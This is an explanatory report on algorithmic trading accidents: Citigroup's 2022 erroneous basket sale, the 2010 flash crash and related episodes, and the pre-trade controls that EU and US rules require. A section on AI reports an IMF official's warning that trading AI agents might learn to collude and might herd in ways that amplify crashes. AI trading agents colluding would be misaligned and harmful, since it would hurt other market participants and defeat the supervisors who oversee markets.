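The trader then checked the size, which made things worse because the only field the trader looked at was wrong. That field was supposed to multiply the number of units by the index price, but the data feed that supplied the price was down, so the system used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, which is what a trader selling $58 million of shares would expect to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

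At 8:56 a.m., a pop-up appeared with a single list of 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible, and reading them all meant scrolling through about 40 screenfuls. Of the warnings, 65 were "hard" blocks, which stopped an order whatever the trader did. The other 646 were "soft" blocks, which the system let the trader override without scrolling down first. The options were "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings", and the trader chose to override.

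A careful reader of the warnings would probably have caught the mistake, because many of them concerned single orders above $50 million, while a $58 million basket of 349 stocks has only about $166,000 in each stock on average. But the one warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list, and it gave no figure because of the broken data feed. Traders were also used to this pop-up. After a small accident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader indicated that they often received it because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that managers did not monitor how traders in the region overrode soft blocks.

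Before the orders went out, one more box, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", came up. It had a short table showing the number of orders still in the basket, 291, and their correct total value, about $196 billion. This was the plainest warning of the morning, but the trader clicked "OK".

**8:56:40 a.m.** The orders reached CitiSmart, the bank's algorithmic trading system. The trader had chosen an algorithm that splits each order into small pieces and trades them over the day, roughly in line with the share's usual trading volume, so CitiSmart did not offer the whole basket to the market at once. CitiSmart's controls also suspended many of the orders after they had begun to trade. The table shows what happened to the 349 orders.

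| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by CitiSmart after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended, and open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

These values add up to $1.4 billion less than the original $444 billion, which matches the amount that Citigroup sold.

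**8:56:46 a.m.** Within six seconds, CitiSmart had also generated 284 alerts, one for every order it had accepted, because each order was worth more than $25 million. The alerts appeared on a screen for staff to check but did not delay the orders. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, anyone looking at the screen could see that all the alerts came from one desk and one trader.

The team that normally watched this screen was on leave. Eight minutes earlier, it had handed over to another desk, which mainly looked after orders from outside clients and did not pass on the alerts. As share prices fell, clients rang to ask what was happening. The staff called other trading desks in the bank and read the newswires to find out, although the answer was on their own monitoring screen. If the loss built up evenly, a phone call to the trader by 8:58:40, two minutes after selling began, could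 have prevented about $41 million of the eventual $48 million loss.

A separate risk team monitored the bank's trading for signs of market disorder. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts the team should have received, leaving it with only eight. The selling had been over for 20 minutes when the team emailed the covering desk at 9:31. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

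**The fall in share prices.** Within five minutes of the start of selling, the MSCI Europe ex UK index was just over 4% below its previous close. The orders traded in 13 countries, including Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The FCA charts seven indices for that morning, including the main Danish and Swedish ones, but gives a figure only for the European index's fall. It says only that the selling "coincided" with a sharp drop in several indices, which lasted a few minutes. The timing makes Citigroup's orders the obvious trigger, but it is harder to say how much of the fall came from other traders and programs that sold in response.

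**9:07 a.m.** The trader opened the bank's risk system for an unrelated reason, to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade properly. The system showed that the desk had an $800 million position that would gain from a fall in shares, concentrated in European shares and growing fast. It should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain from a rise. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and cancelled the orders at 9:10:30, after several attempts.

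The selling lasted 13 minutes and 50 seconds. For about ten minutes, nobody at Citigroup knew that the bank was responsible. Finding and cancelling the order then took another three and a half minutes.

### The limits that Citigroup lacked

Since May 2013, Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard block on the total value of a basket, but the bank had never installed it in London. The limit was $4 billion in May 2022, so the block would have cancelled the whole $444 billion order and prevented the accident.

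London had a hard block of $2 billion on each stock in a basket, so a basket of 349 stocks could be worth almost $700 billion without triggering it. Another hard block, on orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading, would also have stopped everything. But in London it covered only orders that went straight to an exchange or broker, not those that went through CitiSmart's algorithms.

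One of the controls that did work had become too loose. CitiSmart suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far from where it had been when the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile. That was sensible at the time, but nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. On 2 May 2022, the control suspended only eight orders, fewer than it would have at 5%.

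Citigroup fixed most of these problems within two weeks. It cut the limit for each stock to $250 million on 5 May, returned the price threshold to 5% the next day and added a $4 billion limit on baskets on 13 May. The basket limit is still coarse, at nearly 70 times the intended trade of $58 million. It would not stop a slip that turned $58 million into $3 billion, so other controls or the trader would have to catch the mistake.

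The fines came two years later. The FCA started with 15% of the revenue of the desks that had used the order system since May 2013, when New York got its basket limit. It reduced that by 45%, partly for the bank's repairs and co-operation, and then by a further 30% because the bank settled early, which left a fine of £27,766,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank £33,880,000. It considered the failings more serious because it had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018. This was the authority's first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised it on the case.

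Germany's financial regulator fined Citigroup's German company another €12,975,000, according to BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). The company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London, but Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024) explains that it remained responsible for its own controls. At the exchange rates in Zawya's *Citigroup fined 14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses*, the three fines totaled about $92 million, nearly twice Citigroup's loss on the trades, whereas Knight's penalty was less than 3% of its loss.

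### How the two accidents differ

Knight lost almost ten times as much as Citigroup. It lost about three times as much per minute on average ($10.2 million against $3.5 million), and its program ran for a little over three times as long.

Knight's staff saw the problem at the opening but took about 45 minutes to end it, because they didn't know the cause and had no instruction to stop the system before they found it. Citigroup's trader noticed the problem much later but needed only a few minutes to end it, because the order was the trader's own. Supervisors who watch somebody else's program usually face the same difficulty as Knight's staff.

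The automatic controls differed more. Knight had no limit on the orders SMARS sent to the market, so stopping them depended on people who had poor information and no plan. Citigroup's controls blocked more than half of the basket before it reached the selling algorithm and suspended most of the rest afterwards. But they left some decisions to the trader, who let $196 billion of orders through with two clicks. People at Citigroup had far too many warnings, and the pop-up's design made it easier to dismiss them all than to read them. A limit that the trader couldn't override would have worked whether or not anyone read the pop-up.

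### When a control fails without a sign

The Prudential Regulation Authority also describes an earlier accident at Citigroup that looks much more like Knight's. In January 2021, the bank switched off some risk checks in the program that passed its orders on to exchanges, because another system already carried them out. Due to a software bug, the change also switched off the control against duplicate orders and checks on volume and price, and nobody noticed for months.

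In May 2021, a Citigroup client's order in a single stock led the bank's trading system to generate about 600 child orders a second. The exchange noticed the problem at 2:27 p.m., before Citigroup did. By the time the bank's technical staff had obtained approval and cancelled the parent order, at 2:45 p.m., the system had generated 1,066,493 child orders. If the rate was steady, the child orders began at about 2:15 p.m., and around 60% of them came after the exchange had noticed the problem.

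The bank's monitoring staff received no alerts because the bug had disabled the control that generated them. A control that is switched off shows no alerts, just like one that has found nothing wrong, and the only way to tell the difference is to send it something it should block and check that it does. Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them, which the Prudential Regulation Authority counted among the bank's most serious failings.

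Staff can also do damage when they respond to an alert that works. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required a purchase and a sale of the same size at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The employees who dealt with rejections saw only the purchase at first and, like the technicians at Knight, made a reasonable repair to the part of the problem they could see. They split the purchase in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, with no limit on the price. Nobody sent the matching sale. The purchase drove up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

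Regulators were still finding weaknesses of this kind in 2026. The 2 November update of the FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026) lists algorithmic trading controls as a key area. Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*, reported that the regulator had found failures that left monitoring gaps undetected and gave banks trading positions they had not intended to take.

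## What happens when trading programs react to one another?

Trading programs can together cause a crash even when each one works as its owner intended. One program's sales push the price down or the trading volume up, and other programs respond by selling too or by withdrawing their bids. In the best-known case, the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the main share indices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Knight and Citigroup could end their accidents by stopping their own orders, but a firm that stops its program during a crash of this kind may only leave the market with one fewer buyer.

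### How selling feeds on itself

An investor with a lot to sell may set a program to keep its sales at a fixed share of the market's trading volume, because a busy market can usually absorb more. This works as long as the volume comes from people who want to keep what they buy. But volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts among themselves, and a program that measures only total volume can't distinguish those trades from lasting purchases.

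Suppose investors trade 10,000 futures contracts a minute with one another, and each minute a fund's program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. High-frequency traders buy what the fund sells and resell it among themselves, so each of the fund's contracts changes hands ten times within the minute. The fund's first 900 contracts add 9,000 to the volume, bringing it to 19,000, so the program sells 1,710 in the next minute.

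| Minute | Volume in the previous minute | Contracts the fund sells | Fund's total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 19,000 | 1,710 | 2,610 |
| 3 | 27,100 | 2,439 | 5,049 |
| 4 | 34,390 | 3,095 | 8,144 |

If each contract had changed hands only once, the fund would have sold 3,858 contracts in the four minutes, less than half as many. In general, if investors trade B contracts a minute, the program sells a share s of the volume, and each contract it sells changes hands k times, the volume rises towards:

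B ÷ (1 − s × k)

With the numbers above, that is 100,000 contracts a minute, ten times what the investors trade with one another. If each contract changed hands 12 times, s × k would be more than 1, and the volume would keep growing until the fund had nothing left to sell.

High-frequency traders and other market makers also limit how much they hold, because they buy in order to resell. If the fast traders in the example will together hold at most 3,000 contracts, and have not yet found outside buyers, they reach that limit about ten seconds into the third minute. After that, the price has to fall far enough to attract other buyers for whatever the fund sells. Fast traders who decide to reduce their holdings add to the selling.

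A falling price can also drive buyers away. Say the order book contains bids for 5,000 contracts, spread evenly over the 1% below the current price. A sale of 2,000 contracts lowers the price by 0.4%. If programs withdraw half of the bids first, the same sale lowers it by 0.8%, which may be enough to make more programs withdraw theirs.

The fall then spreads to other markets through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it or its equivalent where it is expensive. When futures on a share index become cheaper than the shares in the index, arbitrage programs buy the futures and sell the shares. This adds buyers to the futures market but moves the selling into the share market.

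### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated the crash together. Their staff published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), almost five months after it. Times below are in New York time.

Worries about Greek government debt had already pushed shares down that day. By 2:30 p.m., unfilled bids for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a further fall in the shares it owned. Officials identified the company to the press as Waddell & Reed.

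The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold. For an earlier sale that was at least as large, the company had combined manual trading with several programs that considered price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May, the whole sale took 20 minutes. The most important human decision was the choice of settings, which the company made before the selling began.

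High-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts and built up a holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold about 2,000 to reduce that holding, and the price of the E-mini fell by about 3%. Trading volume jumped, so the fund's program sold faster, although long-term investors and arbitrageurs had probably not yet absorbed the contracts it had already sold.

With too few other buyers, high-frequency traders began buying contracts from one another and reselling them within moments, which the official investigators called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Waiting bids fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

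At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then restarted trading with an auction, as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*. Selling pressure eased, more buyers came in and the price soon began to rise. Five seconds is too short for anyone to investigate a crash, so programs probably entered many of the new bids. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, well into the recovery.

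### Why shares sold for a penny

Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. The firms that normally supplied bids and offers for them had set their programs to pause after an unusually large price move, so that people could assess the situation before trading resumed. Many of these pauses took effect at about 2:45.

The firms told CFTC and SEC staff that their employees then had to work out whether the prices were real or came from faulty data, how much money the firms had lost, and whether their systems could cope with the volume. They also worried that exchanges would later cancel some of the day's trades. A market maker could then have its purchase of shares cancelled but still have to deliver those shares to the buyer it had resold them to. Because so many kinds of securities had fallen together, some feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard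 about yet.

Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could keep up with only some of their usual securities. Live monitoring worked much as the firms had planned, since the programs stopped and people took over. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but so many paused at once that some shares had almost no buyers left.

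Sell orders kept arriving, including ones that small investors had set up in advance to take effect if the price fell below a certain level. Some of these orders traded against "stub quotes", which market makers post far from the current price to meet a formal duty to quote when they don't want to trade. As a result, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. But more than 98% of the shares that changed hands in those 20 minutes traded within 10% of the 2:40 price.

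After the close, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel every trade made at least 60% above or below the share's earlier price. This protected many small investors, but not those who had sold at 55% below. It also confirmed that market makers had been right to worry about cancellations, which may have made them more cautious the next time prices fell sharply.

### The dispute over the cause

According to the official investigators, the fund's sale was the trigger, and other programs' reactions turned it into a crash. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) read the findings as showing that there was "no one culprit". Euromoney's *Hot potato may be a red herring* reported that some people involved in trading were unconvinced by the official explanation.

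CME replied that the fund's sale was legitimate hedging, in line with normal market practice, and that prices had been under pressure well before it began. The 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running.

Those percentages are a weak defence, because much of the volume consisted of contracts that fast traders were about to resell. It is better to compare the fund's sales with the trades of investors who meant to keep their positions. By 2:45, the sellers in that group had sold more than 80,000 contracts net and the buyers had bought about 50,000, a gap of 30,000. The fund alone had sold about 35,000 by then, so the gap would have disappeared without it if everyone else had acted the same way.

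CME's point about market conditions is stronger. The fund sold the other 40,000 or so contracts while prices were recovering, so a sale of that size did not have to cause a crash, but it did when bids were already scarce.

People also disagreed about how the fund sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade at once, which would mean it waited for buyers to come to it. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen, two economists who studied the fund's trades, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade at once. If so, the fund did use up waiting bids, though less aggressively than a seller using only market orders.

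Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the accounts on each side. They used the earlier days to pick out accounts that bought and sold all day without holding much, and classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. Even on 6 May, the two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000, however well their programs worked.

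The researchers then tested, second by second, whether these traders responded to price changes differently during the crash. The slower market makers did, but there was little evidence that high-frequency traders changed how they responded while prices were falling. Even on ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to buy in the seconds when the price was rising and sell when it was falling. They also often bought the last contracts on offer just before the price moved up. On the three earlier days, they made 34% of all purchases that took the best waiting offer, but bought almost 58% of the last 100 contracts before that offer ran out.

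This doesn't clear the high-frequency traders, because a strategy that costs slower traders very little on a normal day can speed up a fall in prices when other buyers are scarce. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms had not triggered the crash but had made it worse, and in 2014 they still wrote that the firms had contributed to it. In the published version, they claim only that the firms' trading pattern did not change. Prices and holdings affect each other, so the statistics can't show which caused the other to change.

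The study also isn't independent support for the official account. CFTC and SEC staff based part of their description of the futures crash on an early version of the study, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

The unchanged pattern is the most awkward finding for supervision. A risk manager who compared how one of these firms' programs was trading with how it had traded earlier in the week would probably have found nothing wrong. The danger came from the state of the wider market, which a single firm's records don't show.

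In the official account, arbitrage spread the crash by passing the selling from futures to shares. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, argue that the trouble arose when arbitrage stopped working. Arbitrageurs normally connect a seller in one market with buyers in others by buying from the seller and reselling elsewhere. Without them, the seller has only the local buyers, and the local price must fall much further.

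As evidence, Menkveld and Yueshen report in their summary on INSEAD Knowledge that prices on different exchanges had stopped matching just before the crash, and that the shares in which arbitrage broke down first were also the first to crash. The order of events fits their theory, but extreme volatility could also have both driven arbitrageurs away and pushed prices down. They call the evidence "suggestive". Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, also found that the division of trading among many exchanges helped explain the most extreme price moves.

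Both views of arbitrage can be right, because they may apply to different minutes. The official investigators found that arbitrageurs were buying futures and selling shares from 2:41, but thought that prices in the final seconds were moving too fast for arbitrageurs to supply enough bids.

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the 2010 flash crash. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. Large sell orders above the current price can cause programs that use order-book data to predict a fall and respond by selling or lowering their bids. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing.

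He was guilty, but how much he contributed to the crash is disputed. The government alleged that his orders helped cause it by making it look as though many traders wanted to sell. Researchers who later reconstructed the entire order book millisecond by millisecond thought it highly unlikely that his spoofing, even if illegal, could have caused the crash. They added that any claim about its cause needs significant caveats.

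On balance, the evidence is strongest that the fund's sale triggered the crash and that a shortage of willing buyers made the sale so damaging. The evidence for Sarao's role is the weakest.

### Treasuries, sterling and cryptocurrency

On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by about 0.16 percentage points and rose again within about 12 minutes, with no news to explain it. This is one of the world's largest markets, and traders use its prices to value many other assets. The bonds and their futures trade separately, but programs link their prices, just as arbitrage links E-minis to shares. The CFTC regulates the futures, while the Treasury, the SEC and the banking regulators share responsibility for the bonds, so no single regulator oversaw the whole market in which the programs traded. Kirilenko and colleagues suggested that events like this might be part of a "new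 normal" for automated markets.

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes, and it soon recovered much of the loss. Few people trade sterling at that hour, so there were few buyers when the fall set off more selling. Some of that selling came from traders who had sold options and had to sell more sterling as the price fell to protect themselves against losses on them. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, saw the event as the latest in a series of flash crashes across a growing range of fast electronic markets, including markets whose size had once seemed to protect them. US shares had a similar episode on 24 August 2015.

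On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices plunged after President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Data firms unofficially estimated that exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of customers' positions within a day. Many customers had borrowed most of the money. If someone puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 to buy $10,000 of a coin, a 10% fall wipes out their stake. The exchange's software sells the position before that happens, to protect the lender. The sale pushes the price down, which brings the next customer closer to a forced sale. Like the fund's program in 2010, the exchanges' software had no instruction to wait for buyers, but it sold because prices had fallen, whereas the fund's program sold faster because volume rose.

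### Could shared AI models make firms act alike?

Some central bankers worry that trading firms will rely on the same few AI models and so buy and sell at the same moments. Suppose 20 firms use AI models to read the news, and each model mistakes one in a hundred harmless headlines for news of a disaster. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, five or more firms will misread the same headline only about once in 730,000 headlines. All 20 firms will misread the same one in a hundred headlines if they use the same model in the same way.

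In both cases, each firm's model is wrong 1% of the time, so a regulator who tested the firms one by one could not tell the safer market from the more dangerous one. Johnson and colleagues' crowding model has a similar implication, because its price jumps when too many programs share too few strategies.

Tobias Adrian leads the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) work on supervising the financial sector. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026), he warns that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems responding to the same information in parallel. He cites IMF research in which some AI-based funds changed their holdings much faster than traditional ones. Such rapid changes can amplify price swings when many models react to similar signals.

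Researchers have observed the faster trading, but it is not evidence that AI models have already caused a crash, and Adrian doesn't claim that they have. In his view, AI's effect on trading has so far been "evolutionary rather than disruptive", and in normal conditions it can make trading cheaper and increase liquidity. He notes that herding, in which traders copy one another or react in the same way, is older than AI. The accounts of the 2010 crash all explain it without AI.

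Experiments offer some evidence, but from simulated markets. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI in a setting where the danger resembled a bank run, in which people withdraw money because they expect others to. Q-learning programs, which learn from repeated trials how well each action works, coordinated closely but were prone to extreme runs. Large language models were less prone to runs but behaved differently from one another and were hard to predict.

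This complicates the worry about shared models, because language models are the kind of AI that firms are most likely to buy from the same few suppliers, yet the Q-learning programs were the ones that moved together in the experiment. But a supervisor may find it harder to set limits for unpredictable programs. Neither result shows what would happen among real firms, which add their own data, instructions and risk limits to a model.

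The questions for discussion at an Atlanta Fed panel in May 2026, *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), still included whether common AI models could produce new forms of herding. According to the website Future Nexus, the Bank of England has begun to simulate such herding with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has raised the idea of market-wide kill switches that would stop trading if AI agents made a stressed market more volatile.

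Such a switch would be hard to build for markets that have no central exchange. In a June 2026 speech, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian (2026) said that AI could bring fast automated trading to assets that people trade less often and mostly in private deals, where circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well. He also said that AI agents might learn to collude. He wants supervisors to collect better data on which firms use which models and what they hold, and that data could be used to test these forecasts.

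## Which automatic checks must an order pass?

A trading program's orders leave the firm through a gateway, where pre-trade controls test each one. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) lists the tests firms must carry out. The US equivalent for shares and other securities is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule under which it fined Knight Capital. Neither law sets numerical limits, so each firm decides how large an order may be and how many messages a program may send.

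### One order through the gateway

This table uses the earlier example of a program's order to buy 400 shares at €10.01, worth €4,004. The limits are invented, but the tests are those that EU firms must apply.

| Test | Example limit | The order |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 5% of the last price, €10.00 | €10.01 |
| Maximum value | €50,000 | €4,004 |
| Maximum quantity | 5,000 shares | 400 shares |
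| Message limit | 200 messages a second | 35th message this second |
| Position limit | 20,000 shares | Firm would hold 6,400 |
| Credit or capital limit | €1 million in holdings and waiting orders | Total would reach €310,000 |
| Repeated executions | 500 | 12th |

The order passes every test and goes to the exchange.

A price collar rejects orders priced too far from a reference price, which here is the last trade. Firms must set different collars for different instruments, because a 5% move may be unusual for a large company's shares but ordinary for a small company's.

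The limits on value and quantity each catch orders that the other misses. An order for 400 shares at €2,000 each is well within the quantity limit but worth €800,000. An order for 400,000 shares at ten cents each is worth only €40,000, but it is 80 times the quantity limit and might be more than the market trades in a day.

The message limit covers new orders, changes and cancellations. It stops a faulty program from flooding an exchange, but it shouldn't be too tight, because a firm that has used up its messages may be unable to cancel orders it no longer wants.

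Position and credit limits apply to everything the firm has bought or might buy, so an order that is harmless by itself can still break them. Under Article 15 of the regulation, firms must base these limits on factors such as their capital, trading strategy and how long they have traded with algorithms. American rules call the limit on a customer a "credit" limit and the limit on the firm's own trading a "capital" limit.

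These limits have to count orders as soon as the firm sends them. The SEC refused some firms' request to count only completed trades, because a fast program can build up a large exposure before the first trades are reported. But most of a market maker's orders never trade. If it has 1,000 orders like the one above waiting, worth about €4 million in total, and only one in 50 usually trades, it will probably buy about €80,000 of shares. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount waiting orders according to how likely they are to trade, provided they keep checking the model behind the discount. Such a model is likely to be most wrong in a crash, when sellers may take every bid the firm has in the market.

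The last test counts how many times a trading strategy has run. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee switches it back on. This catches a fault that position limits miss. Suppose a program keeps buying 400 shares at €10.02 and selling them at €10.01. It loses €4 each time and never holds more than 400 extra shares. With two orders per round, the message limit would allow 100 rounds a second, or a loss of €24,000 a minute. The limit of 500 rounds stops the program after five seconds, with a loss of €2,000. The employee can then take time to decide whether to restart it, because the losses have stopped.

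### A mistyped order

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced Rule 15c3-5, gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on order value would block both or neither. A 5% price collar around $2 would immediately reject any order above $2.10, including the mistaken one.

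This slip would probably cost little even without a collar. A limit order trades at the best price available, so the buyer would normally get two shares for about $4.

The reverse mistake is far more dangerous. Someone who wants to sell 2 shares at $2,000 might enter an order to sell 2,000 shares at $2. If the software multiplies the two numbers, it again gets $4,000 and lets the order through. The exchange would then sell 2,000 shares to the highest bidders, at any price down to $2. Those shares were worth $4 million before the sale. A price collar would catch this mistake too, and so would a value limit that used the market price instead of the typed one.

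A price collar does not catch an order whose only error is the quantity. If a trader enters 40,000 shares at €10.01 instead of 400, the order passes the price collar in the table but fails the quantity and value tests. An order for 4,000 shares passes all the tests, although it is ten times too large. To catch it, the firm would need a limit below 4,000 shares, which might also block correct orders.

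### Who has to keep the limits

Before an algorithm goes live in the EU, Article 8 of the European Commission's regulation requires the firm to set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm will trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up and the number of venues it may use. The regulation's preamble calls for "cautious limits" even if the algorithm has already worked well on another exchange. UK regulators check firms against the same standards, as in the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

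Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches orders, to block certain orders automatically. These are orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. The chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

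The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these limits. Before the rule, some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code, without any checks by the broker. Traders called this "naked" access. It was faster, but the broker was legally responsible for trades that it might not know about and could not stop. Some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls, but the SEC objected that such a customer "would be policing itself".

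A broker may use software from an exchange or another independent supplier, but only the broker may change the limits. It can hand some legal checks, such as whether a customer may trade a particular share, to another broker that knows the end customer better, but it can't hand over the financial limits. EU firms that give clients electronic access must similarly run their own controls, whatever controls the client has.

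The SEC's rule doesn't cover ordinary futures contracts, such as the E-minis at the centre of the 2010 crash. The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) make exchanges responsible for the checks on these contracts. Firms also have voluntary standards, including *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) from FIA, the futures industry's trade association. An earlier FIA presentation shows that the trader, the broker and the exchange can each run many of the same checks. This duplication helps because a fault that disables one firm's control will probably leave the others working.

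### Limits that block and limits that warn

All the tests in the table must be hard blocks, which stop an order. Many firms add soft blocks, which the trader can override. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA treats hard blocks as compulsory and strongly recommends soft blocks, set at lower levels so that the warning comes first. For example, a firm with a hard block at €50,000 might set the soft block at €20,000.

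According to ESMA, a limit doesn't count as a hard block if a trader or the trading desk can override it, even with a third party's agreement. Traders also must not get around a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. ESMA recommends that traders have to do something active to override a soft block, such as retyping the order's details. At Citigroup, where one click dismissed hundreds of warnings, retyping the size might have led the trader to notice that they had used the wrong box.

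US regulators also require firms to stop the order before it reaches the market. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff rejected "chase and cancel", in which a firm sends an order that breaks a limit and immediately sends a cancellation. The order could trade before the cancellation arrives. The staff also rejected scrambling a bad order so that the exchange can't process it, since malformed messages could cause problems for the exchange.

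Firms haven't always met this standard. FINRA's *Market Access Controls*, a set of findings from 2017, describes bond-trading firms whose systems warned about orders over the limit but didn't stop them. Another firm's system let through a customer's first order over the credit limit and blocked only later ones, which doesn't help if the first order is large enough.

### Why the numbers are hard to choose

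If the program in the example sends 100,000 sound orders on a volatile day, and 1% of them are priced more than 2% away from the last trade, a 2% collar would block 1,000 sound orders. A 10% collar would block hardly any, but it would let a faulty program pay €10.90 for a €10 share, overpaying by €3,600 on an order for 4,000 shares.

Tight limits cause problems beyond lost trades. Employees who deal with 1,000 harmless blocks a day will want to raise the limit, and will probably examine each block less carefully. Tight collars can also stop market makers from updating their bids and offers when prices are moving quickly, which is when other investors most need someone to trade with.

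Separate credit limits on each exchange can also block orders that are within a customer's total credit. In an example from the SEC, a broker gives a customer $1 million of credit and access to five exchanges, with a separate control on each. To keep the total within $1 million, the broker can allow $200,000 on each exchange. The customer then can't place a $300,000 order on one exchange, even if it has no orders on the other four. A single control that adds up the orders on all five would avoid this, but it has to collect the figures from every exchange in time to check the next order.

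Duplicate orders are especially hard to detect because two identical orders a moment apart may be one order sent twice by mistake or a large order deliberately divided into equal parts. When firms raised this problem, the SEC told them to consider the type of customer and its past trading. That advice is reasonable, but a firm must still guess how a new customer or strategy will behave.

Loose limits are probably the more common weakness, because nobody at the firm notices them on an ordinary day. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of its examiners' findings, describes firms whose limits were unreasonable for their type of business and firms that could not show how they had chosen them. Some firms exempted whole categories of order from their price controls, including aggressively priced orders, for which those controls are most useful.

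ESMA reviewed firms' controls with national regulators in 2024, after the 2022 fall in Nordic share prices that Citigroup's mistake had set off. Most firms had controls, but their practices varied and were not always robust. In the 2026 briefing, ESMA asks firms to do the following:

- involve traders, risk managers and compliance staff in setting the limits, with help from IT;
- use quantitative data and write down the reasoning, taking into account the type of trading, how easily each instrument trades and how volatile it is;
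- consider the risks from trading signals that AI models generate, even if a conventional program turns those signals into orders;
- count how often each limit blocks an order, and use the figures when revising it.

Tracking how often each limit blocks orders takes little effort and helps show whether the limit is set well. A limit that blocks orders every hour is probably too tight for the way the firm trades. One that hasn't blocked an order in a year may be far too loose, or may have stopped working.

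ESMA also considers it good practice, where feasible, to measure how the firm's own orders move the market and to adjust the limits during the day. Adjusting them could keep a collar from blocking sound orders when the market turns volatile. But collars that widen automatically whenever prices swing would also widen when the firm's own faulty program is causing the swings, so they need a maximum width.

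### When the firm wants to send a blocked order anyway

Automatic checks sometimes block legitimate orders. For example, a pension fund that changes its investments once a year may have a good reason to send an order 20 times its usual size. Article 15 of the European Commission's regulation allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances. The exception must be temporary and apply to a specific trade. Risk management staff must verify it, and a designated person must authorise it. ESMA expects firms to put this procedure in writing in advance.

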